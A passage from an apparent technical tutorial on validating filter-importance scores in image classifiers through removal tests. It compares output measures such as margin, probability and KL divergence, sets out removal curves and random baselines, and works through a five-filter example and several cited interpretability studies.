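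A single logit is a reasonable choice when the classifier turns each logit into a probability separately, without softmax, because adding the same amount to every logit then changes the probabilities. Classifiers for chest X-rays usually work this way, since one X-ray can show several conditions. Shah and colleagues normally measure the margin of the correct class, but for a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on chest X-rays, they used the logit for an enlarged heart. The scores they fitted to this logit had a correlation of about 0.7 with the measured effects when they removed 5% of the filters, and 0.6 when they removed 10%.

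The usual training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, so if the original prediction was correct, the log-probability drop on an image equals the rise in its loss. Molchanov and colleagues judge scores against the change in loss after removing one filter, which, with the usual loss, is an average log-probability drop for the true class.

Accuracy loss is easy to explain but coarse. With two classes, lowering the right class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't change accuracy, but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 adds a full error. Removing a single filter often changes very few predictions, as with the bed filter in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, so many filters have accuracy losses tied near zero, which makes a rank correlation less informative. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of language models, describes the share of flipped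 predictions as a "hard" counterpart of the change in logit difference, and argues that the logit difference better reflects how well an intervention worked.

The coarseness of accuracy matters less for large groups of filters. *Towards Optimal Filter Pruning with Balanced Performance and Pruning Speed* (2020) zeroed random groups of filters in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a small image set, and found that the fall in accuracy was almost proportional to the change in loss. This result does not extend to single filters, whose effects on accuracy may be too small to see.

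### Saturation

A probability cannot rise above 1, so it responds less and less to the logits as a prediction becomes more confident. With two classes, the margin determines the probability exactly:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Lowering the margin from 8 to 5 reduces the probability from 0.9997 to 0.9933, a drop of only 0.006. Lowering it from 2 to −1 reduces the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, a drop of 0.612. The second drop is almost 100 times as large, although the margin falls by 3 in both cases. Log-probability and KL divergence behave in much the same way.

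| Margin before and after | Margin drop | Probability drop | Log-probability drop | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 5 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 2 to −1 | 3 | 0.612 | 1.186 | 0.829 |

*Learning to Infer* (2026) proves a general limit for KL divergence. If no logit changes by more than $b$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \le e^{2b}\,(1 - \max_k p_k)$$

Lowering a two-class margin from 8 to 5 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering one logit by 1.5 and raising the other by 1.5. With $b = 1.5$, the limit on the KL divergence is about 0.0067, not far above the true value of 0.0054. When a network is almost certain, only a very large change in its logits can produce a large KL divergence.

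Whether saturation is a fault depends on the claim being tested. A drop of 0.006 is correct if the claim is about the network's final answer, because the network gives practically the same answer without the filter. The margin drop of 3 is the better measure if the claim is about how much evidence the filter supplies for the class.

Averaging over images can make probability drops rank filters differently from margin drops because the probability saturates at large margins, even though the two rankings agree on any single two-class image. Suppose the network has a margin of 8 on a clear photograph and 2 on a blurred one. Removing filter A lowers only the clear photograph's margin, to 5, and removing filter B lowers only the blurred photograph's margin, to 1. Filter A has the larger average margin drop, 1.5 against 0.5, but filter B has the larger average probability drop, 0.075 against 0.003.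 An average probability drop mostly reflects the images on which the network was unsure.

When a prediction is confident, its probability also changes little after the removal of a filter that works against it. If the probability is 0.9933, removing such a filter can raise it by at most 0.0067, no matter how much the margin grows. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise warns that measuring probability can miss components with a negative effect. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes the same problem for low probabilities. A component may push an answer's logit well below the average, but softmax can turn both that logit and an average one into probabilities near zero.

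These differences can affect conclusions as well as individual numbers. Activation patching replaces a model's internal values with values from another input, much like the resampling described earlier. *Towards Best Practices* used it to find where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Measuring probability put more emphasis on the last token (a word or part of a word) of the sentence's subject than measuring logit difference did. With one way of corrupting the input, the ratio for this emphasis was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With another, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

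The log-probability saturates only near a probability of 1. If removing filters lowers a class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability drops by only 0.0099, but the log-probability drops by 4.6. The log-probability can still distinguish the effects of removing large groups of filters when the class's probability is already near 0. However, a few images with tiny probabilities can dominate the average log-probability drop.

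### Which class to follow

Four of the measures track the output for a single class, usually the one the network originally predicted. *CausAdv* (2024), a method for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and records the change in that class's probability. A filter counts as a cause of the prediction if removing it lowers the probability. A rise means the filter was supporting some other class.

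When an image is misclassified, removing filters can have opposite effects on confidence in the predicted class and the true class. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023) ranked filters by their responsibility for mistakes and switched off the top 50. Confidence in the wrong class fell by 25%, while confidence in the right class rose. The removal therefore counts as damage if the test measures the predicted class, but as an improvement if it measures the true class. An importance score can match only one of these results, so the description of a test has to specify which class was measured.

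The same study mentions that confidence may also fall because zeroed filters begin to contribute equally to all classes, which spreads the probability more evenly. Recording where the lost probability goes helps to check for this. If a cat prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the difference spreads over hundreds of classes, the network may simply have become less certain. If the difference all goes to *dog*, the filter probably helped to tell cats from dogs.

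An average probability is also a poor measure of how many predictions changed. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, removed filters from an image classifier in order of how strongly a reconstruction method tied them to the tail of one Birman cat. After 70% of the filters were removed, the average probability of the Birman class on the Birman test images was 0.61. The network would still classify every image correctly if each had a probability of 0.61, but it would get 39% wrong if 61% of the images had a probability near 1 and the rest had a probability near 0.

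### KL divergence

KL divergence takes all the classes into account. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.887 to *cat*, 0.089 to *dog* and 0.024 to *car*, and removing filters swaps the values for *dog* and *car*. The probability drop and log-probability drop for *cat* are both zero because its probability has not changed, but the KL divergence is 0.084.

The formula averages the logarithm of $p_k/q_k$ over the classes, weighting each class by its original probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. If the classes occurred with the original probabilities, the KL divergence would be the average extra loss from predicting with the altered network instead of the original.

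KL divergence is never negative, although single terms in its sum can be, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore measures how far the output moved but not in which direction, so removing a filter produces a positive value whether it raises or lowers the predicted class's probability.

Putting the original distribution first, as in the table of measures, gives the most weight to classes that had high probability before the filter was removed. A class whose probability falls from 0.3 to 0.001 adds 1.71 to the sum, while one whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.3 subtracts only 0.006. Reversing the order of the two distributions changes these weights and can change the ranking of the filters, as the example below shows.

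When a prediction is very confident, almost all the weight is on one class, and the KL divergence comes close to that class's log-probability drop. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) found a similar overlap when comparing measures for choosing which layers of a "student" language model to patch, with a stronger "teacher" as the reference. KL divergence gave the most consistent results. Perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the words that actually occur, came fairly close. The paper explains that the two should carry very similar information when the teacher is strong. Cosine similarity between the models' last-layer activations did significantly worse overall.

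### Five filters and three classes

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Five filters feed the last layer of a classifier for cats, dogs and cars. The network averages each filter's activation map into one number, its pooled activation. For each class, it then multiplies each pooled activation by a weight and adds up the results.

| Filter | Pooled activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | Car weight |
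|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| F4 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| F5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The cat logit is 4.7, the sum of 3.0 from F1, 0.8 from F3 and 0.9 from F4. The dog logit is 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 and the car logit is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.887, 0.089 and 0.024.

Setting F1's map to zero lowers the cat logit to 1.7 and leaves the others alone. The probabilities become 0.281, 0.565 and 0.154, so the cat probability drops by 0.606 and the prediction changes to *dog*. The KL divergence is

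$$0.887\ln\frac{0.887}{0.281} + 0.089\ln\frac{0.089}{0.565} + 0.024\ln\frac{0.024}{0.154} \approx 1.020 - 0.164 - 0.045 = 0.811$$

Removing each filter in turn, with the others in place, gives the following results for *cat*.

| Filter removed | Logit drop | Margin drop | Probability drop | Log-probability drop | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.606 | 1.150 | 0.811 |
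| F2 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.066 | −0.072 | 0.062 |
| F3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.108 | 0.130 | 0.039 |
| F4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F5 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.0004 |

F4 is the most active filter, but it raises all three logits by 0.9, so the prediction doesn't depend on it. Only the logit drop is nonzero for F4, and it is larger than the drop for F3. F2 supports *dog*, so removing it raises the cat probability. Removing it also lowers the dog logit by 1.5, to 0.9, but the margin grows by only 1.3 because *car* becomes the strongest rival. F5 affects only *car*, which is not the strongest rival, so its margin drop is zero although the probabilities change slightly. Accuracy would change only when F1 is removed, since no other removal changes the predicted class.

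Three scores can be tested against these results. The first is mean activation, which here is the pooled activation. The second is each filter's signed contribution to the cat logit minus the dog logit, which equals its pooled activation times its cat weight minus its dog weight. These contributions are 3.0, −1.5, 0.8, 0 and 0. The third is the absolute value of that contribution.

| Score | Rank correlation with logit drop | With probability drop | With KL divergence |
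|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Signed contribution | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Absolute contribution | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Measured by the logit drop, mean activation looks almost as good as the signed contribution, largely because mean activation and the logit drop both rank F4 near the top. The other two measures reveal the mistake. Five filters are far too few for a real test, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands.

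The direction of KL divergence also affects the ranking in this example. With the original distribution first, F2 scores 0.062 and F3 scores 0.039. With the altered distribution first, F2 scores 0.040 and F3 scores 0.047, so F3 ranks above F2. F1's score rises from 0.811 to 1.007, so computing it is a convenient way to check whether software takes the two distributions in the intended order.

KL divergences from successive removals do not add up either. Removing F3 changes the output by 0.039, and then removing F1 as well changes it by a further 0.989. The KL divergence between the original and final outputs is 1.353, more than the two steps' total of 1.028. With an ordinary distance, the direct distance between two points is never more than the total through a third, but *Learning to Infer* notes that KL divergence does not obey this rule. The margin drops do add up in this example (3.0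 + 0.8 = 3.8), because the last layer is linear and *dog* remains the strongest rival. The margin is therefore a more natural measure for scores meant to predict the damage from removing a group of filters by summing over its members.

### Matching the sign of the score

The signed contribution and its absolute value contain nearly the same information, but each does well on one measure and badly on the other because of F2. F2 has the lowest signed score of the five filters, −1.5, which correctly predicts that removing it will raise the cat probability the most. Removing it also changes the output a lot, so F2 has the second-highest KL divergence. Testing the signed score against KL divergence would therefore count this correct prediction as a serious error.

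To avoid the mismatch between signed and absolute values described earlier, the output measure must be signed if the importance score is signed, and unsigned if it is not. The drop in margin, probability or log-probability is signed, while KL divergence and the absolute value of the margin drop are unsigned.

The absolute change in the cat probability and the KL divergence are both unsigned, but they can still rank filters differently. Removing F3 changes the cat probability by 0.108 and removing F2 changes it by 0.066, but removing F2 produces the higher KL divergence because it cuts the dog probability to about a quarter of its former value. The absolute contribution has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the absolute change in the cat probability and 0.97 with the KL divergence.

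The same mismatch has occurred in pruning research. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compared several scores with the measured effects of removing filters from a ResNet-18. One was Optimal Brain Damage, an older score that can be negative. The researchers squared its values before computing the correlation, to match how they had measured the removals, but kept the signs when pruning. They attribute a discrepancy in the score's results to this difference.

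When results are averaged over images, the average of the absolute changes can differ from the absolute value of the average change. If removing a filter raises the loss by 0.3 on one image and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the average absolute change is 0.3, but the absolute change in the average loss is zero. Molchanov and colleagues compute their Taylor score for each image separately and then average the absolute values, but they define their unsigned reference measure as the absolute change in the loss over the whole dataset. A filter that helps on half of the images and hurts on the other half would therefore score high, while its measured importance would be close to zero. Averaging each image's absolute change in loss would make the measure match the score.

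### Why KL divergence is about half a variance

For small changes, a simple formula approximates KL divergence and explains most of its behaviour. Let $\delta_k = z'_k - z_k$ be the change in the logit of class $k$. Substituting the softmax formula for $p_k$ and $q_k$ gives an exact expression:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\Big(\sum_k p_k e^{\delta_k}\Big) - \sum_k p_k \delta_k$$

For small $\delta_k$, $e^{\delta_k}$ is approximately $1 + \delta_k + \delta_k^2/2$, and $\ln(1+x)$ is approximately $x - x^2/2$. Let $\bar\delta = \sum_k p_k\delta_k$ be the average change, weighted by the original probabilities. The logarithm then becomes $\bar\delta + \tfrac12\sum_k p_k\delta_k^2 - \tfrac12\bar\delta^2$, and subtracting $\bar\delta$ cancels the only term that is not squared:

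$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k(\delta_k-\bar\delta)^2$$

The sum is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. Raising every logit equally gives no variance, so F4 scores zero. Reversing the sign of every change leaves the squares the same, so the sign is lost. When one class has nearly all the probability, the weighted average is very close to that class's change and the variance is small, which explains the saturation. Halving all the changes divides the KL divergence by about four but only halves the margin drop, provided the same class still has the highest logit among the other classes.

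The formula also shows why an ordinary gradient score cannot predict KL divergence. Before any filter is removed, KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Gradient times activation, with KL divergence as the output, would therefore be zero for every filter, and the first useful term is the squared one.

Mathematicians call such a sum of squares and products a quadratic form, and write it as $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$. The matrix $H$ has $p_k(1-p_k)$ on its diagonal and $-p_kp_j$ elsewhere, and is the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the logits. To express the result in terms of a filter's map, let $\Delta a$ be the change that the removal makes to the map and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the map's values. Then $\delta \approx J\Delta a$, and

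$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a^\top J^\top H J\,\Delta a$$

When removing a filter sets its map to zero, this amounts to computing gradient times activation for each class's logit and taking half the weighted variance of the results.

In the five-filter example, the estimate for F5 is 0.00047 and the true KL divergence is 0.00045. The estimate for F1 is 0.452, little more than half of the true 0.811, because removing F1 is not a small change. The estimates still rank all five filters correctly, so their rank correlation with the measured values is 1. A high rank correlation therefore does not show that an approximation gives accurate values.

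### A test on 303 removals

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the Fisher estimate on the features of a language model rather than on filters. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Picozzi used one from layer 12 of Pythia-410M, a small language model, and chose 71 features using one set of texts. In a second set, 57 of them were active in at least one text, which gave 303 combinations of text and feature. For each test, Picozzi set one active feature to zero and measured the KL divergence over the model's whole vocabulary.

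The Fisher estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.069 to 0.136, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Measuring the same removals by their effect on a few tokens chosen in advance changed which of two scores did better. The first score was the absolute value of gradient times activation, which language-model researchers call attribution patching. The second was the ratio of the squared predicted effect on the chosen tokens to the Fisher cost, which is proportional to the predicted KL divergence. The table gives each score's correlation with two measures.

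| Measured effect | Gradient times activation | Effect-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute size of the effect on the chosen tokens | 0.987 | 0.525 |
| Share of the total probability change that fell on those tokens | 0.506 | 0.935 |

Gradient times activation did well when the measure was the size of an effect, and the ratio did well when the measure was selectivity, because those are the quantities the two scores estimate. As with the five filters, neither score is simply better. The value of 0.525 is for the ratio, not for the Fisher estimate of KL divergence, which reached 0.997.

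The 0.997 is not very surprising, because the Fisher estimate is an expansion of the quantity that Picozzi measured, and its calculation includes the exact change that the removal makes to the activations. The result shows that these 303 changes were small enough for the expansion to rank them correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the Fisher estimate is a good general score of importance. Activation size reached 0.896 without any information about later layers, but that result comes from the features of one autoencoder in one layer of one model. It may do much worse for filters, and in the five-filter example its correlation with KL divergence was zero.

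The approximation gets worse as the change grows. With small disturbances in 11 language models, the ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. For larger changes, the next term in the expansion matters. Picozzi splits this term into one part that depends on the skew of the logit changes and another that comes from the curvature of the network between the removal and the output. In an analysis of four prompts, leaving out the curvature made the average error in this term about 20 times larger. Removing a whole filter from an early layer can be a large change with many nonlinear steps after it, so the Fisher estimate for filters is worth checking against some measured removals.

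### Recording several measures

All six measures can be computed from the same runs of the network, so computing more than one takes almost no extra computation if the logits are saved. The logits for VGG-16's 4,224 filters, with 1,000 images and 1,000 classes, take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide for language-model researchers, treats agreement between several measures as stronger evidence than any single measure. When they disagree, it favors the logit difference. It recommends KL divergence when the aim is to compare the full output rather than performance on a specific task. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* uses a second measure to support a negative result. Besides the near-zero correlations with accuracy after retraining, it reports correlations with the final test loss of 0.038 for weight magnitude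 and −0.009 for the Taylor score. Neither was distinguishable from zero, so the coarseness of accuracy is unlikely to explain why the correlations with it were so weak.

Recording several measures also makes it easy to report only the most flattering one. An advocate of mean activation could quote the 0.72 from the five-filter example and omit the 0.30 and 0.00. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the main measure before computing any correlations, based on what the score is claimed to show, and then reporting the other results beside it.

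## Removing high-scoring, low-scoring and random filters

In the most common removal test, the tester ranks all the filters by their scores on one set of images, then runs the network on another set while removing more and more filters, starting with the highest-scoring. Plotting the chosen output measure against the number of filters removed gives a removal curve. The tester repeats the process starting with the lowest-scoring filters, then again in random order as a baseline. If the score is faithful, the output measure should fall fastest when the high-scoring filters are removed first and slowest when the low-scoring filters are removed first, with the random curve in between.

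For a global score, it is important to rank the filters on one set of images and test the ranking on another, because a ranking can fit quirks of the images that produced it. For a local score, the tester ranks and removes filters on the same image, then repeats this on many other images and averages the curves.

### Removal curves for the five-filter classifier

The five-filter classifier from the last section is small enough that every curve can be computed exactly. Signed contribution ranks its filters F1, F3, F4, F5, F2, with F4 and F5 tied at zero. Mean activation ranks them F4, F1, F2, F3, F5. The table shows the probability of *cat* as the filters' maps are set to zero one after another. The random column is the average over all possible groups with the same number of filters.

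| Filters removed | Signed contribution, high first | Signed contribution, low first | Mean activation, high first | Mean activation, low first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

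With the signed contribution, removing low-scoring filters first raises the probability, because F2 is removed first. Filters that work against the class are at the bottom of a signed ranking, and filters that do nothing are in the middle. With an unsigned score, the curve for removing low-scoring filters first should start out flat.

Mean activation seems worthless after one removal. Both of its curves are still at 0.89, while a random removal lowers the average to 0.76 because it removes F1 one time in five. After two removals it looks good, with 0.28 when high-scoring filters are removed and 0.79 when low-scoring ones are, so reporting only one of these rows would be misleading.

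The area between the curves uses all the rows. If $\rho$ is the fraction of filters removed, the area is

$$A = \int_0^1 \big[P_{\text{low first}}(\rho) - P_{\text{high first}}(\rho)\big]\,d\rho$$

Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.61 for the signed contribution and 0.19 for mean activation. A useless score would give zero on average. All the curves meet at the right-hand end, because the order no longer matters once every filter has been removed. In this example they meet at one third, because all three logits are then zero.

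### How many filters to remove

A score meant to explain a prediction has to identify the few most important filters, so the first removals matter most and should be made in small steps. A score for choosing which filters to delete has to be accurate at the low end of the ranking instead. Removing two or three filters from a large network may not change the output measurably, and a network that has lost nearly all its filters fails whatever the order of removal. It is best to fix the range of removals before drawing the curves, since a range picked afterwards can favour almost any score.

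Shu's compression experiments show how much the range can matter. They kept only some of the channels in the last layer of a frozen network and trained a new linear classifier on them. The energy score ranks channels by the strength of their responses. Covariance volume repeatedly adds the channel whose responses have the most variation not explained by the channels already chosen. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, with the standard deviation over 50 random selections.

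| Channels removed | Covariance volume | Energy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.16% | 86.94% | 87.64 ± 0.52% |
| 80% | 83.32% | 83.21% | 84.25 ± 0.31% |
| 90% | 77.57% | 79.72% | 78.64 ± 1.07% |
| 95% | 68.30% | 64.90% | 60.41 ± 3.61% |
| 98% | 45.54% | 43.50% | 40.39 ± 3.08% |

At 80%, channels selected using either score performed worse than randomly selected channels, by about three standard deviations. At 95% and 98%, they performed better than the random average. Shu trained a new classifier each time, so the results measure how well a classifier can perform using the remaining channels, not which channels the original network used. However, the curves for scored and random selection can also cross in this way without retraining.

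### How many random draws to take

A ranking produces one curve, while random orders produce many. The standard deviation across the random draws is the right measure for judging whether the ranking's curve lies outside their spread, because the standard error of their mean shrinks as the number of draws grows. At 98% in the table, covariance volume is 5.15 points above the random average. This is nearly 12 standard errors but only 1.7 standard deviations, so a few of the 50 random selections may well have matched it.

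Counting gives a simpler check that needs no assumption about the shape of the spread. If a score is useless, its result is equally likely to take any place among the random ones. The chance that it does more damage than all of $R$ random groups is then

$$\frac{1}{R+1}$$

A ranking no better than random has a 25% chance of beating all three random draws of filters, so three draws alone cannot make a convincing case for a single ranking. The chance falls to 5% with 19 draws and about 2% with 50.

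### Ranking within a layer or across the network

Scores from different layers are often on different scales. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, scored each filter of a ResNet-50 by the average size of the loss gradient over its weights, and found much larger values in early layers than in late ones. They suggest this is because early filters detect edges and textures, which appear in most images, because the work is divided among fewer filters in early layers, and because an early filter's effects build up through all the later layers. Ranking all the filters in the network by raw score would put early filters at the top for almost any image.

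They therefore standardised the scores. If $s_k$ is the raw score of filter $k$ on one image, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that filter's raw scores over a validation set, the standardised score is

$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Standardising the scores makes layers easier to compare but changes what a score means. A filter that matters greatly to every image has a high mean score, so its standardised score can be close to zero on each of them. Removing filters with low standardised scores may therefore do serious damage even if the scores are valid.

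The comparison between layers is also not entirely fair. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, the 2023 follow-up, points out that equal standardised scores are equally unusual only if the raw scores have the same kind of distribution. A score at least three standard deviations above the mean occurs in about one in 740 images under a bell curve, but about one in 55 under an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. The follow-up found that the standardised ranking is biased with respect to layer depth. It proposed ranking filters by the estimated probability of so high a score, using a curve fitted to the top tenth of each filter's scores. This ranking showed less of the bias, but the two performed almost equally well in removal tests on ImageNet.

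Ranking filters within one layer keeps differences between layers from affecting the comparison, but requires a separate set of curves for each layer. If the ranking covers the whole network, each random group should contain as many filters from each layer as the scored group does. Otherwise the test partly compares layers instead of scores.

### Channels tied to one cat's tail

In the Birman cat experiment, Shu ranked the channels of a classifier's last layer using a single photograph. Shu marked the cat's tail by hand and used a reconstruction method to turn each channel's signal back into a picture. A channel's score is the share of its picture's energy (the sum of squared pixel values) that falls inside the marked area. The paper does not specify which of its networks this experiment used.

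With the ranking fixed, Shu set the channels' pooled outputs to zero in highest-scoring-first, lowest-scoring-first and random order, reran the classifier on every Birman test image and averaged the probability it assigned to *Birman*. The random column shows the average result over 50 random orders.

| Channels removed | High-scoring first | Random | Low-scoring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
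| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking clearly contains information about the class, and it carries over from one photograph to others. However, most of the separation comes from removing high-scoring channels first. At 70%, the curve for that order is 0.22 below the random curve, while the curve for removing low-scoring channels first is only 0.05 above it. By a rough calculation from the values in the table, about three quarters of the area between the two outer curves lies below the random curve.

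This is partly because random removal leaves little room for improvement. Keeping a random 30% of the channels still gives an average probability of 0.83, so even an ideal ranking could add at most 0.17. The score also measures relevance to the tail, not to the whole class. Channels that respond to a Birman's blue eyes or dark face would have low tail scores, so removing low-scoring channels first would delete them early, even though they could support the prediction just as well. The lowest-scoring 30% of the channels alone still gave a probability of 0.61, so they contribute substantially to the prediction.

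Whether 0.88 is distinguishable from 0.83 depends on the spread of the 50 random orders. With a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.88 would be far outside the spread, but with 0.04 it would be well within it. The advantage also disappears towards the end of the range, where the low-first curve drops steeply. Shu attributes the drop to the need to keep a diverse enough set of channels.

The result would have been easier to judge with another curve, for channels ranked by their contribution to *Birman* relative to the other classes. These channels feed the classifier directly, so if the classifier is linear, as in the paper's other experiments on convolutional networks, their signed contributions can be computed exactly, as for the five filters. Ranking the channels this way would show how far apart the curves can get, and how much of that separation the tail score achieves.

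### Eight filters for each class

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a removal test on a small network with 224 filters in three layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They had built a system that stores statistics about each filter and retrieves filters in response to questions in plain English. Its ranking rests on class selectivity. If $p_f(c)$ is class $c$'s share of the total when filter $f$'s mean activations for the ten classes are added up, then

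$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{H(p_f)}{\ln 10}, \qquad H(p_f) = -\sum_c p_f(c)\ln p_f(c)$$

The value is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. As printed, the formula gives one number per filter and does not identify the class to which the filter responds most strongly, so that class is presumably found from the mean activations. For a given class, the system retrieves only filters whose strongest association is with that class.

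Chouman and colleagues set the maps of eight such filters to zero after ReLU and measured accuracy on the class. Accuracy fell from 100% to 61.7% on average over the ten classes. Removing eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

Accuracy starts at 100% because the experiment used only test images that the intact network had classified correctly. Removing filters could therefore lower accuracy but not raise it. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and removing some filters turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy over all the images falls by one point, from 80% to 79%. It falls by 2.5 points over the 800 images that were originally right and rises by 5 points over the other 200.

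Selecting images in this way exaggerates the damage from removing any filters, including random ones. It does not easily explain the 34.7-point gap between the retrieved and random filters, because both groups were tested on the same kind of image. However, the 38.3-point fall does not measure the loss in the network's ordinary accuracy on a class.

The text gives 100 images per class, but the caption of the results table gives 1,000. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so using 1,000 would require a network that classified every one correctly, and 100 is more plausible. The researchers also computed the filter statistics on the 10,000 test images, so the ranking and the removal shared images. This probably made little difference, because each statistic is an average over many images and the removal used only a small part of them.

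The experiment used only three seeds to draw random groups, but it covered ten classes, and removing the retrieved filters did more damage than removing random ones in all ten. If the ranking were useless and the classes independent, that would happen about once in 1,000 times. The gap was unusually small for deer, at 4.7 points. The network has 24 filters selective for deer, compared with 29 to 57 for each of the other classes.

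The gap grew with the number of filters removed, from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, or roughly four to five points per filter. This suggests that each class depends on a group of filters, with no single filter responsible for most of the effect.

In a separate experiment, the researchers amplified eight filters associated with a target class, multiplying their activation maps by 30, 50 or 70, while the network processed an image of another class. The prediction switched to the target class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. When the researchers chose filters by selectivity, without requiring the target to be their strongest association, the prediction switched in 58.9% of trials. Activations that large never occur in normal use, so the removal results are better evidence of what the network ordinarily relies on.

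Neither the cat-tail experiment nor this one rules out that the chosen filters are important to every class. Both measured a class's output only on images of that class, and removing filters that the whole network depends on would lower that output too.

### Using another class as the comparison

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in a ResNet-50 by measuring two classes at once. They first computed each channel's contribution to the highest logit on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For this they used integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, much as conductance does. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to express these contributions as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called modes, each of which assigns a weight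 to every channel in a layer.

For each class, they removed the channels with the highest weights in the mode most correlated with that class. They recorded accuracy on that class and on another class chosen at random, each divided by the intact network's accuracy. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels, picked from the two most correlated modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected.

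Their summary measure is an area between two removal curves, but the curves describe two classes instead of two orders of removal. With $A_{\text{other}}$ and $A_{\text{target}}$ for the areas under the two accuracy curves,

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{target}}}{A_{\text{other}}}$$

If the area is 0.8 for the other class and 0.2 for the target, the specificity is 0.75. Removing filters that every class needs would lower both curves equally and give a specificity near zero. Some classes are easier to disrupt than others, which could distort a single comparison, but averaging over many random pairs of classes evens this out.

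Modes found in the contributions were more specific than modes found in the activations, and eliminating the target class required removing fewer channels. This agrees with Leino and colleagues' earlier finding that a measure of influence identifies the units a class needs better than average activation does. Specificity rose sharply between the network's sixth and seventh blocks. As in the study by Chouman and colleagues, the removal test used images from the same set that produced the ranking.

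Comparing with another class shows whether the damage is specific to the target class, but not how much damage removing a random group of channels of the same size would do to that class. A full design would therefore measure both classes after removing the high-scoring channels and after removing random ones. If the class-specific score is faithful, only the target class's performance should fall sharply, and only when the high-scoring channels are removed.

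Melander and colleagues also tested ViT-B, a vision transformer, by removing hidden-layer units instead of filters. Removing an entire layer of one type from a single block lowered performance by only about 10%, so even a perfect ranking of that layer's units could produce an area of at most about 0.1. Before comparing areas between layers, it helps to remove each layer completely and see how far the output can fall.

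The activation-based ranking failed differently on another set of ViT-B's units, those passed from one block to the next. Removing its top units in the deeper half of the network hurt other classes more than the target class. A unit can respond strongly to a class and still make the network less likely to predict it. A curve for the target class alone would have shown only that the ranking was weak.

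### Tests in which removal should help

Some scores, such as the gradient score of Levin and colleagues, are meant to identify the filters that cause a mistake. If they do, removing high-scoring filters should improve the prediction. The gradient score is based on the loss, which compares the network's output with the true label. A high standardised value means that the loss on a given image is unusually sensitive to the filter's weights.

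They tested it on every ImageNet validation image that their ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each image, they removed up to 100 of the highest-scoring filters, less than half a percent of the network, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random filters or lowest-scoring filters.

| Measure | Highest-scoring | Random | Lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the wrong class, 100 filters removed | Fell by up to 30% | Fell by about 7% | No effect |
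| Confidence in the true class | Rose most at about 20 filters, then declined | Rose much more slowly | No significant effect |
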